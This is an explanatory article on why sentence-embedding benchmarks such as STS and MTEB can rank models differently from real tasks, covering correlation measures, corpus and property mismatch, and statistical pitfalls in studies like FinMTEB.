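# Why benchmark scores can fail to predict performance on real tasks: mismatched texts and mismatched properties

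## What sentence embeddings are and how benchmarks score them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare machine-learning models, and engineers use the published scores to choose a model for their own tasks. This works if the models rank in roughly the same order on the task as on the benchmark. Sometimes the order differs because the benchmark's texts differ from the task's texts, because the benchmark's score depends on properties that the task does not use, or both. The best-documented case is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence so that software can compare or classify texts.

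An engineer choosing an embedding model for the search box on a company's help pages has many options. Zhang (2026), in *Which Embedding Model Should You Actually Use in 2026?*, notes that new models appear every few weeks, each said to top some leaderboard. Engineers usually start with the leaderboard of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which scores models on many datasets and task types. Radu Gheorghe also advises starting there in hamel.dev's *Choose and Fine-Tune an Embedding Model*. But the engineer has no scores for the company's help pages, and knowing where the leaderboard's scores come from helps in judging whether they can be used instead.

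### From sentences to numbers

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers with a fixed length. Gemini Embedding 2, which Google released as a preview in March 2026, produces 3,072 numbers per text. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation. Whole vectors are useful when compared with each other, because a good model gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

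*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea behind embeddings to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. A program can therefore learn a vector for a word from the words around it. The simplest sentence embedding is the average of its words' vectors. Newer models run the whole sentence through a neural network.

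The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

Suppose a toy model gives each sentence a two-dimensional vector. "The parcel arrived late" gets (3, 4), "My delivery came two days after the promised date" gets (4, 3), and "The soup needs salt" gets (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine for the parcel and the delivery is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and for the parcel and the soup it is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0. The parcel and delivery vectors are about 16 degrees apart, while the parcel and soup vectors are at a right angle. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8)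 would change neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction. Without the division by length, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, longer vectors would get higher scores, and in vectors made from word counts, more frequent words have longer vectors.

For the help pages, the software embeds every article once and stores the results. When a customer types a query, it embeds the query, computes the cosine with each stored vector and lists the articles from highest to lowest. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, show how much time this approach saves. BERT, a language model from 2018, can compare two sentences by processing them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way takes about 50 million comparisons and some 65 hours on one graphics processor. Embedding the 10,000 sentences takes about five seconds, and computing the cosines takes another hundredth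 of a second.

### Semantic textual similarity

Semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks are one way to test an embedding model. People rate sentence pairs from 0 to 5 for closeness in meaning, and a model scores well if its cosine similarities follow the ratings.

STS began as a contest open to any program that took two sentences and returned a number, whether or not it used embeddings. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) ran the first round, described in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, at SemEval, a workshop where teams submit systems for a shared language task. Thirty-five teams submitted 88 sets of results. As late as 2017, the winning entry averaged the outputs of four neural networks and three models that used hand-designed features, including edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another).

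The organisers had trouble finding suitable sentence pairs, because nearly every pair drawn at random would have been unrelated. So they took pairs from existing collections: news sentences from a paraphrase dataset, one-sentence descriptions that people had written of short videos, machine translations next to human ones, and dictionary definitions. They sampled the news and video pairs at several levels of overlap in wording, to get a spread of similarities. The mix of sentences in STS is therefore artificial, chosen to give examples for every part of the scale.

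Later rounds added headlines, image captions and forum posts. *SemEval-2016 Task 1* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2016) took its forum pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using only its less technical subjects, such as cooking and travel. Posts there are often a paragraph or longer, but the organisers represented each question by its title and used a summarising program to cut each answer to one sentence.

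Most people who mention STS now mean the STS Benchmark, which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) selected from the English data of 2012 to 2017 in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. It has 8,628 pairs: 4,299 from news, 3,250 from captions and 1,079 from forums. Only 254 of the 1,379 test pairs come from forums, so scores mostly reflect performance on news and captions. The sentences are short, with average lengths of about 9 to 14 words in the yearly English sets behind the benchmark.

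The scale looks like this, with examples that Cer and colleagues reprint from an earlier round:

| Rating | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | The same except for minor details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly the same, but something important differs | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore,' John said" |
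| 2 | Different, with some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Different, on one topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

The scale measures how nearly two sentences mean the same thing, which is narrower than whether they are about the same topic. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are closely related but not very similar. The sentences about birds flying out of the nest and into it get only a 2, although a person searching for texts about nesting birds would presumably want both.

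The raters are mostly crowd workers with no training in linguistics. In 2012 they earned 20 cents for every five pairs. The organisers included a pair they had already rated in each batch and discarded the work of anyone whose ratings correlated poorly with their own. Five people rate each pair, and the average becomes the official rating.

Scoring an embedding model on all this takes four steps:

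1. The model embeds both sentences of every pair.
2. A program computes the cosine for each pair.
3. The program lines up the list of cosines with the list of human ratings.
4. It computes the correlation between the two lists, which papers usually multiply by 100.

Cosines and ratings are on different scales, but this doesn't affect their correlation, which depends only on whether the two lists rise and fall together.

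In this form, STS came to be used outside the contest. Cer and colleagues offered the STS Benchmark to researchers working on representations of meaning, and by 2019 Reimers and Gurevych were testing their new embedding model on seven STS-style datasets. In *Just Rank*, Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) describe similarity tasks as the de facto evaluation method for embeddings, and point out that the STS datasets were meant for finding the best similarity system, not as a gold standard for embeddings in general. People who used embeddings mostly wanted them for tasks other than scoring similarity.

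### Correlation and ranking measures

*Pearson correlation* (r) measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and SemEval used it as the official STS score.

*Spearman's rank correlation* (ρ) replaces each number with its rank in its own list and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It also runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 whenever the two lists have the same order, even if the gaps between values differ.

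If people rate four sentence pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them cosines of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the order matches perfectly, so ρ is 1. But r is only about 0.90, because the jump to 0.9 makes the relationship nonlinear. A single outlier can distort r much more than this. *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* (Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych, 2016) illustrates the problem with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all have r = 0.816. In one of them, an outlier lowers the correlation of points that otherwise lie on a straight line, and in another, an outlier creates the whole correlation. The organisers of the 2012 contest had already listed the choice of measure as an open issue. Reimers and Gurevych later used ρ for Sentence-BERT because of these problems with r, so STS scores from different papers may not be comparable.

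Both correlations weight every sentence pair equally. Evaluating search engines requires measures that focus on the top of the results list, and two such measures are common.

*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. If the right help article comes first for one query, second for another and fourth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

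*Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) scores a ranking of results that can be more or less relevant. It adds up the results' relevance grades, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the highest sum that any ordering could reach. Reimers and colleagues count the first result's grade in full and divide the grade of each later result, at position $i$, by $\log_2 i$. If a model ranks three articles with grades of 2, 0 and 3 in that order, the sum is 2 + 0/1 + 3/1.58, or about 3.89. The best order gives 3 + 2/1 + 0 = 5, so the nDCG is about 0.78. Another common version divides by $\log_2(i+1)$, which also discounts the second position, and gives 0.82 for the same list. nDCG@10 means that only the first ten results count.

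### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

An STS score comes from an *intrinsic evaluation*, which measures the quality of the model's representations directly, apart from any application. An *extrinsic evaluation* measures the results of a task that uses the model. For the help pages, that would mean running the search with each candidate model and counting how often customers' queries bring up the right article. The task in an extrinsic evaluation is called the *downstream task*. In research, it is usually a test set that stands in for a real job, such as a collection of film reviews that a simple classifier has to sort into positive and negative using only their embeddings.

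Jurafsky and Martin call extrinsic evaluation the most important kind, but grant that intrinsic evaluation is useful. Intrinsic evaluation is attractive mainly because it takes less work. STS already includes ratings, so anyone can run a new model on it in minutes. An extrinsic test of the search box needs real queries and somebody to decide which articles answer them.

Whether a benchmark counts as extrinsic depends on what is being tested. In 2012, Agirre and colleagues presented STS as an *extrinsic* evaluation because it would show how much a component such as word-sense disambiguation (working out whether "bank" means a river's edge or a lender) adds to a larger similarity system. Similarity was the application for that component, but it is only a preliminary test for an embedding model intended for a search engine.

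### Why the order can change

People who choose a model by its STS score assume that a model which does better on the benchmark will do better on the task. Reimers and colleagues made this assumption measurable. An intrinsic evaluation has high *predictiveness* when it ranks systems in nearly the same order as the extrinsic evaluation, and low predictiveness when the two rankings are mostly unrelated. The sizes of the scores don't matter. If three models get 80, 75 and 70 on STS and 52, 50 and 41 on the search task, choosing by STS score still gives the best model for search, even though all three score lower there.

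A model's STS score is the Spearman's ρ between its cosines and human ratings across *sentence pairs*. Spearman's ρ is also a natural measure of a benchmark's predictiveness, but there it is calculated between benchmark scores and task scores across *models*. A model can therefore score 0.85 on STS while the predictiveness of STS for some task is close to zero.

Several studies have found that STS scores predict downstream results poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the benchmark's texts overlap little with the task's, and because the benchmark tests different properties from the ones the task needs.

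*Corpus mismatch* is a difference between the benchmark's texts and the task's texts in source, subject, length or vocabulary. A translation agency has this problem if it ranks applicants on newspaper articles and then gives the winner patient leaflets to translate. Both tasks use the same skill on different material, and the applicant who came third on the articles may know far more medicine. The engineer with the help pages has the same problem if the benchmark scored the models on headlines and photo captions.

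*Property mismatch* is a difference between what raises a model's benchmark score and what makes the model useful for the task. Imagine a law firm that needs someone to catch errors in contracts. If it tests applicants on its own contracts but scores them on typing speed, the texts match the job but the ranking is of little use. In STS, a model scores higher if it places a pair rated 1 below a pair rated 2. That ordering matters little for a search engine that shows ten results, as long as both pairs stay well below the good matches.

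The two mismatches need different fixes. Testing on new texts with the old scoring rule would help the translation agency but not the law firm, which needs a new scoring rule and can keep testing on its contracts.

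## Measuring how well a benchmark predicts a task

It makes sense to check whether a benchmark misranks models for a task, and how badly, before looking for the reason. The check requires a set of models with scores on both the benchmark and the task.

### The procedure

Suppose the engineer with the help pages runs an extrinsic test of the search box with twelve embedding models. The engineer then looks up the same models' benchmark scores, ranks the models on both lists and computes Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is short:

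$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Say ρ comes out at 0.60. Twelve other models would have given a somewhat different number, and the engineer wants to use the benchmark on models that don't exist yet. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. The usual approximation converts ρ to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin there, and converts the two ends back:

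$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad \text{margin}=\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a ρ of 0.60 and twelve models, z is 0.69 and the margin is 1.96/3, or 0.65. The interval for z therefore runs from 0.04 to 1.35, which converts back to a ρ between 0.04 and 0.87. The benchmark could predict performance on the help pages very well or hardly at all. Adding models narrows the interval slowly, and estimating a ρ of 0.40 to within about 0.1 either way takes some 270 models.

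Ronald Fisher derived this interval for Pearson's r, so it is only approximate for Spearman's ρ, and it is rough when there are only a few models. It also assumes that the models are independent, which is often false. For very small sets of models, an exact permutation test is safer. It computes ρ for every possible order of the models, and the p-value is the share of orders that give a ρ at least as far from zero as the observed one. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is below 5%.

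*RehearsalBench* (2026) applies the procedure to language models. The benchmark tests whether a model can predict what happens when a company changes something, and the paper compares models' benchmark scores with their scores for predicting the results of real changes. Across 12 models, ρ between the two sets of scores was 0.92 (p = 0.0002 in a permutation test with 10,000 random shuffles). Excluding two changes at US banks lowered ρ to 0.73. Sonnet came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place scored within 0.2 of each other.

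If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a ρ of 0.40 means that when somebody compares two models, the one with the higher benchmark score is also better at the task about 64% of the time. For a ρ of 0.83 it is about 82%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some papers report Kendall's τ, which is calculated directly from pairs. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines τ as the number of pairs in the same order on both lists minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

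Counting pairs makes it easy to compare a benchmark with rankings that are already available. In the *RehearsalBench* study, ranking models by their price per output token put 67% of pairs in the right order for the real changes. The figure was 60% for LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A new benchmark should at least order more pairs correctly than price does.

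### Six models and sixty-seven

Wang and colleagues use six models to illustrate the weak relationship between STS and downstream tasks. They give each model's score on the STS Benchmark (STS-B) and on SST2, a classification task with sentences from film reviews.

GloVe averages ready-made word vectors. InferSent is a neural network trained on sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The other four models start from BERT. BERT-cls uses the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, and BERT-avg averages the vectors of the words. BERT-flow and BERT-whitening adjust such averages so that they spread more evenly over all directions.

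| Model | STS-B score (rank) | SST2 score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 47.95 (4) | 79.52 (6) | 4 |
| InferSent | 70.94 (3) | 83.91 (3) | 0 |
| BERT-cls | 20.29 (6) | 86.99 (1) | 25 |
| BERT-avg | 47.29 (5) | 85.17 (2) | 9 |
| BERT-flow | 71.76 (2) | 80.67 (4) | 4 |
| BERT-whitening | 71.79 (1) | 80.23 (5) | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 58)/(6 × 35) = −0.66. Anyone choosing by STS-B would take BERT-whitening, which ranks fifth on SST2, and reject BERT-cls, which ranks first. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, the model with the higher STS-B score has the lower SST2 score.

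This negative correlation is uncertain because it rests on only six models. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 126 give a ρ at least this far from zero, so p is 0.175. The approximate confidence interval runs from −0.96 to 0.33. The value of ρ also depends heavily on which models are included. It is −0.40 without BERT-cls. Without GloVe, the other five models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, so ρ is −1, which is statistically significant.

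Wang and colleagues scored 67 models in their main experiment. Across these models, ρ between STS-B and SST2 is +0.40, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.59, whereas it was negative in the table of six. If the true ρ is about 0.40, a random draw of six models gives a negative ρ roughly one time in four, but a ρ as low as −0.66 only about one time in fifty. The table of six is an example of how badly STS-B can misrank models, not a reliable estimate of how STS-B usually relates to SST2.

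The main experiment compares eight similarity datasets with eight classification tasks. Seven of the similarity datasets use the STS approach of rating one pair at a time. The eighth, STR (for semantic textual relatedness), is newer, and its annotators compared sentence pairs with each other. These are the correlations for STS-B and STR:

| Task | What the classifier has to decide | ρ with STS-B | ρ with STR |
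|---|---|---|---|
| SciCite | Why a scientific paper cites another | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| MR | Whether a film review is positive | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| CR | Whether a product review is positive | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| MPQA | Whether a short phrase is positive | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| SUBJ | Whether a sentence is subjective | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| SST2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| SST5 | The same, on a five-step scale | 0.37 | −0.23 |
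| TREC | What kind of answer a question calls for | 0.35 | −0.14 |

The other six STS-style datasets gave correlations between 0.08 and 0.52, so the weak results are not specific to STS-B. With 67 models, the interval for ρ excludes zero only if ρ is at least about 0.24 away from it. By that standard, STS-B weakly predicts performance on seven of the eight tasks. STR correlates negatively with all eight, but only its correlation with MPQA meets the standard. For the other seven, the data are compatible with no correlation between STR scores and task performance.

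The eight tasks are less varied than they look. Five involve telling positive from negative opinions, and Wang and colleagues point out that results on MR and SST2 correlate well. They added SciCite because earlier researchers had found a bias towards sentiment in SentEval, the toolkit that supplied the other seven tasks. They also left out two SentEval tasks because they closely resemble STS. This was reasonable, since including them would have amounted to checking STS against itself, but it means the results cover only classifying one text at a time, while many applications of embeddings compare two.

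### Tasks that compare two texts

In *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022) tested how well STS-B predicts performance on two tasks that depend on comparing texts.

One task was scoring machine translations. People had rated how well translations from seven languages into English preserved the meaning. Each model computed the similarity between each machine translation and a human one, and the model's score was the Pearson correlation between these similarities and the ratings. The procedure is almost the same as for STS, but the texts are different.

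The other task was passage retrieval with MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages. For each query, the model had to reorder 1,000 candidate passages, and its score was the mean reciprocal rank. This task looks much less like STS because the queries average about 6 words and the passages about 66, and each passage is marked only as relevant or not.

Abe and colleagues used 23 models, from simple word counts through word vectors to Sentence-BERT. Surprisingly, the less similar task gave the better result:

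| Task | Models | ρ with STS-B | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring translations | 23 | 0.40 | −0.01 to 0.70 |
| Passage retrieval | 21 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.93 |

The second row has 21 models because Abe and colleagues left out two word2vec entries that would have taken too much computation. The intervals overlap only between 0.62 and 0.70, so for these models STS-B was probably a better guide to retrieval than to translation scoring. STS can therefore predict performance on some downstream tasks. The engineer who needs a search model for the help pages might have done quite well choosing one by its STS-B score.

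The Sentence-BERT model mpnet, which gives each text a single vector, scored 0.86 on STS-B, while BERTScore, which matches two texts word by word, scored 0.55. On the translations, however, BERTScore scored higher, with 0.76 to mpnet's 0.66. Abe and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to differences between the datasets in sentence length, vocabulary and how fine the ratings are.

Other research on translation is also inconsistent. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) cites two earlier studies that compared translation systems' quality with the STS scores of embeddings taken from those systems. Cífka and Bojar (2018) found a negative correlation, and Libovický and Madhyastha (2019) found a strong positive one.

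All these results come from older models, and recent ones may behave differently. The newest models in the experiments by Wang and Abe date from around 2021, and many are word vectors from before 2018, which hardly anyone would now consider for a search engine. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues studied 25 contemporary models on five MTEB tasks. For pairs of matching texts, such as a query and its answer, they measured how far the two texts share the same nearest neighbours among the embeddings. This measure and a related one correlated with task scores at up to 0.97. Neither is an STS score, and 0.97 is the best of several values, but the result shows that an intrinsic measure can track task performance closely among recent models.

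### Misreading the evidence: FinMTEB

A study that tests only a few models can easily find no significant correlation between benchmark scores and task performance, even if the two are correlated. Readers may then conclude that there is no correlation, which is a much stronger claim.

*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) is a financial counterpart to MTEB with 64 datasets, 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. It covers seven task types: classification, clustering, retrieval, reranking, pair classification, summarisation and STS. The texts include annual reports, financial news, earnings call transcripts and consumer complaints. Their sentences average 26 words, counting punctuation marks as words, compared with 18 in MTEB.

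MTEB and FinMTEB therefore have the same types of task and different texts, which makes them a good pair for studying corpus mismatch. Tang and Yang computed Spearman's ρ between models' results on the two benchmarks for each type of task:

| Type of task | ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Classification | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reranking | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| Clustering | −0.70 | 0.18 |
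| Pair classification | −0.30 | 0.62 |
| Summarisation | 0.60 | 0.28 |

None of these is significant. Tang and Yang conclude that a model that does well on MTEB does not necessarily do well on financial tasks. In the EMNLP conference version of the paper, they go further and call performance on general benchmarks "a poor predictor of success on financial tasks".

The results come from too few models to support this. The paper describes a comparison of seven models, but the p-values fit five. With seven, a ρ of −0.80 would have a p-value of about 0.03 and would count as significant. The correlations also fit five. Without ties, five models can only produce multiples of 0.1, which is what the table contains, and seven models can't produce any of the values in the table.

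With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level in an exact test only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exact reverses. There are 120 possible orders, so either result has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. If two neighbouring models swap places in an otherwise perfect match, ρ drops to 0.90 and the p-value rises to 10/120, or 0.083. The approximate interval for the retrieval correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.79 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

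*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that also compares benchmarks, sensibly doesn't treat the correlation between two benchmarks as evidence either way if they have fewer than twenty models in common. The study's only negative correlation between two benchmarks was based on eleven shared models.

Overall scores tell a different story from the task correlations. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark, list average MTEB and FinMTEB scores for all seven models:

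| Model | MTEB (rank) | FinMTEB (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 (1) | 63.09 (2) |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 (2) | 59.98 (4) |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 (3) | 64.75 (1) |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 (4) | 58.95 (5) |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 (5) | 61.36 (3) |
| instructor-base | 59.54 (6) | 54.79 (6) |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 (7) | 54.31 (7) |

The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so ρ is 0.75. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.96. The paper describes the two sets of results as uncorrelated. This evidence is weak too, but it suggests a fairly strong positive relationship. A bank that picked the top model on MTEB would have got the second-best model for finance, 1.7 points behind the best.

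Tang and Yang also use analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in a set of scores among possible causes. For each type of task, they drew 50 examples from MTEB or FinMTEB and scored a model on them, repeating this 500 times for each of the 14 combinations of seven models and two benchmarks. They then compared the variation associated with the model to the variation associated with the domain (general or financial text). The domain had a highly significant effect on every type of task. In classification, it accounted for 56.82 units of variation (sums of squares), compared with 4.17 for the choice of model.

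This shows that score levels differ between the two benchmarks, but not that the models rank differently. If every model scored 20 points lower on financial text, the domain would have a large effect and the ranking would stay the same.

To find out whether the domain affects some models more than others, the analysis needs a third term, an interaction between model and domain. Tang and Yang's analysis doesn't have one, as we can tell from the residual degrees of freedom, which are the number of scores minus the number of quantities estimated from them. There are 6,992 for most tasks, and an interaction term would have lowered that number by six. Even finding an interaction wouldn't establish that the models' ranking changes, since models can lose different amounts and stay in the same order.

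The tiny p-values are not very informative either, because they partly reflect the number of repetitions. Drawing 5,000 samples per combination instead of 500 would have made the test statistics about ten times larger without adding any new texts or models. The domain also did not always account for the most variation. In retrieval, it accounted for 6.16 units, while the choice of model accounted for 104.25.

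FinMTEB contains a hint that rankings can change in finance. On its English STS datasets, a simple method based on word counts scored 0.48, while the best of 14 neural models scored 0.44. Tang and Yang suggest that annual reports reuse standard phrases, so exact word matches are unusually helpful. But this result comes from two datasets, and the differences among the models there were not significant (p = 0.10).

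### A narrow range of models

Even with many models, ρ depends on how much their abilities differ. Models with very different abilities are easier to rank than similar ones, so ρ tends to be higher for them.

For Pearson's r there is a formula for this effect, and it gives a fair idea of what happens to ρ. If the correlation is $r$ in a wide set of models, and a narrower set has $u$ times the spread in benchmark scores, the correlation in the narrower set is about

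$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.80 drops to 0.55 if the spread in quality is half as large, and to 0.13 if it is a tenth as large. The relationship between benchmark and task is the same in each case, and the correlation drops only because quality varies less.

Models' scores on STS-B now differ much less than they did. Wang and colleagues' six models scored between 20 and 72, while three current embedding models in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) score 93.2, 93.4 and 93.7. Repeating the 2022 experiments with only models like these would probably give a correlation near zero, regardless of what STS-B measures.

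Correlations between benchmark scores and other measures of performance can be low when the models compared are similar in score or ability. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares models' benchmark scores with their performance at judging other models' answers. Some benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with this performance, but the correlations were relatively low on a group of test items about chat, where all the models got 90 to 95% right. In *The Price of Intelligence*, among models in a narrow band of ability, raw accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with an overall estimate of capability.

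A wide range of model quality can also mislead. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models that are strong on the task above five that are weak, but its order within each group is unrelated to their order on the task. On average, ρ over all ten models will be 0.76, yet the benchmark won't help someone choose among the five strong ones. The calculation should therefore include only models that the user would seriously consider. For a search engine in 2026, that excludes most of the 67 models from 2022.

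### Noisy scores

Every score contains some luck, because a different set of test items would have given a slightly different result. Luck on either test scrambles the order of models and pulls the correlation towards zero. The attenuation formula, which is also exact only for Pearson's r, describes by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{benchmark}}\times R_{\text{task}}}$$

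$R$ is a test's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the true correlation between two tests is 0.80 and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be around 0.80 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.59.

The engineer's own test could easily be this noisy. If it has 400 queries and a typical model answers 80% correctly, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reliability is then 3²/(3² + 2²) = 0.69, and even with a noise-free benchmark, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.67. Noise lowers the correlation more when the models are closely matched. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability is 0.2 and the same true correlation would appear as 0.36.

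Leading language models often have nearly equal scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes pairs of recent models that both got at least 171 out of 180 responses right and differed by a single correct response, or 0.56 percentage points. The standard error of a 95% score on 180 questions is about 1.6 points, so luck largely determines which model in such a pair scores higher.

Two small benchmarks can therefore rank models differently without any mismatch in what they test. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables containing text, calculates the expected τ between the rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same kind and size. The expected τ approaches 1 as the number of datasets grows, and the pair of models that is hardest to separate determines how fast.

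One can estimate a test's reliability by randomly splitting its items in half and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula, which corrects for their shorter length, gives a reliability of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the whole test. An observed correlation of 0.45 between the test and a noise-free benchmark then suggests a true correlation of 0.45/√0.67, or 0.55. The correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it doesn't make up for a small number of models.

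### Near-duplicate models

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose ten models give a ρ of 0.50, with an interval of −0.19 to 0.86. Adding two barely altered copies of each model brings the total to 30 and leaves ρ at about 0.50, but the interval narrows to 0.17 to 0.73. It now excludes zero, even though the copies provide no new evidence.

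Many of Wang and colleagues' 67 models are related in this way. Thirty-eight of them are 19 sets of word vectors, each listed once with post-processing and once without. Ten of the 19 are versions of GloVe that differ only in training text or vector length. Most of the neural models are variants of BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. The number of independent models is therefore certainly below 67. If it is about 15, which is a guess, the interval for STS-B and SST2 widens from between 0.18 and 0.59 to between about −0.14 and 0.76.

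Near-duplicates can also shift the correlation. When Wang and colleagues compared models with and without post-processing, the processed version had a higher STS-B score in every case but a lower MPQA score in 97% of cases. Each such pair lowers the correlation between the two scores, and the 67 models include dozens of these pairs. Because this might bias their results, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 34 models without post-processing. The correlation between STS-B and MPQA rose from 0.21 to 0.63. STR's correlations, which had all been negative, now ranged from −0.08 to 0.28. The correlation between STS-B and SST2 barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41.

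So the correlation with SST2 is still weak in the smaller set, while the even weaker correlation with MPQA was largely due to which models were included. Across the eight tasks, STS-B's correlations range from 0.38 to 0.63 in the smaller set, which is better than the 0.21 to 0.53 in the main results but still far from a dependable guide.

The study by Abe and colleagues has a similar weakness. Six of its 23 entries are versions of BERTScore, computed in three ways with each of two language models. The one version with published figures for both tests did much better on translations than expected from its STS-B score. If the other five behave alike, the calculation counts a single disagreement between the tests six times. Counting the six as two would widen the interval for translation scoring to about −0.07 to 0.72, even if ρ stayed at 0.40.

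One simple check is to keep only one model from each family and see whether ρ changes much. With enough families, the interval can also be estimated by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing ρ each time. The engineer with twelve models should check where they come from before trusting any interval, because if eight are versions of the same base model, the comparison has closer to five independent models than twelve.

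## Comparing the benchmark's texts with the task's texts

Computing ρ requires task scores, which the engineer with the help pages may not have yet. The engineer can look for corpus mismatch without them by comparing the help pages with the benchmark's texts. A mismatch doesn't always make the benchmark rank models wrongly, because unfamiliar texts can lower every model's score without changing their ranking.

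### Equal and unequal drops

Suppose model A scores 70 on a benchmark and model B scores 65. If both score 10 points lower on the help pages, they get 60 and 55, and A is still the better choice. If A drops by 15 points and B by 5, they get 55 and 60, and choosing by benchmark score would pick the worse model. The order reverses when the leader drops more than its rival and the difference between the drops is larger than the original lead. A small difference can therefore reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but not of two models 20 points apart.

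*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a case in which models' scores fell by nearly equal amounts. SHELF is a benchmark for library work, made of documents that language models wrote to fit Library of Congress categories. Many of the documents contain the names of their own categories, which makes them easier to classify. When Bommarito deleted these words, the average score of 21 models at identifying a document's subject fell from 0.80 to 0.76, but the models' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.987). Deleting the same number of random words changed the average by less than 0.001, so the drop didn't come from shortening the documents.

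Models' scores often drop by different amounts because the models were trained on different data. A model trained on texts like the task's has an advantage on that task that a general benchmark won't show. For example, Tang and Yang made Fin-E5 by further training a general model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, on financial texts. Fin-E5 averages 0.677 on FinMTEB, compared with 0.648 for the original model.

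Training in the right field doesn't make up for a weak model, however. FinBERT, an older model trained on financial text, averages only 0.42 on the same benchmark. *ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 models on chemical texts, and the three with scientific or chemical training finished near the bottom, level with plain BERT. The researchers suggest that newer training methods matter more than training in the field. The older models learned by guessing hidden words, whereas most newer ones also learned which texts belong together by training on pairs. In medicine, *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a general model, Nomic Embed Text V1, beat every medical model except the paper's own.

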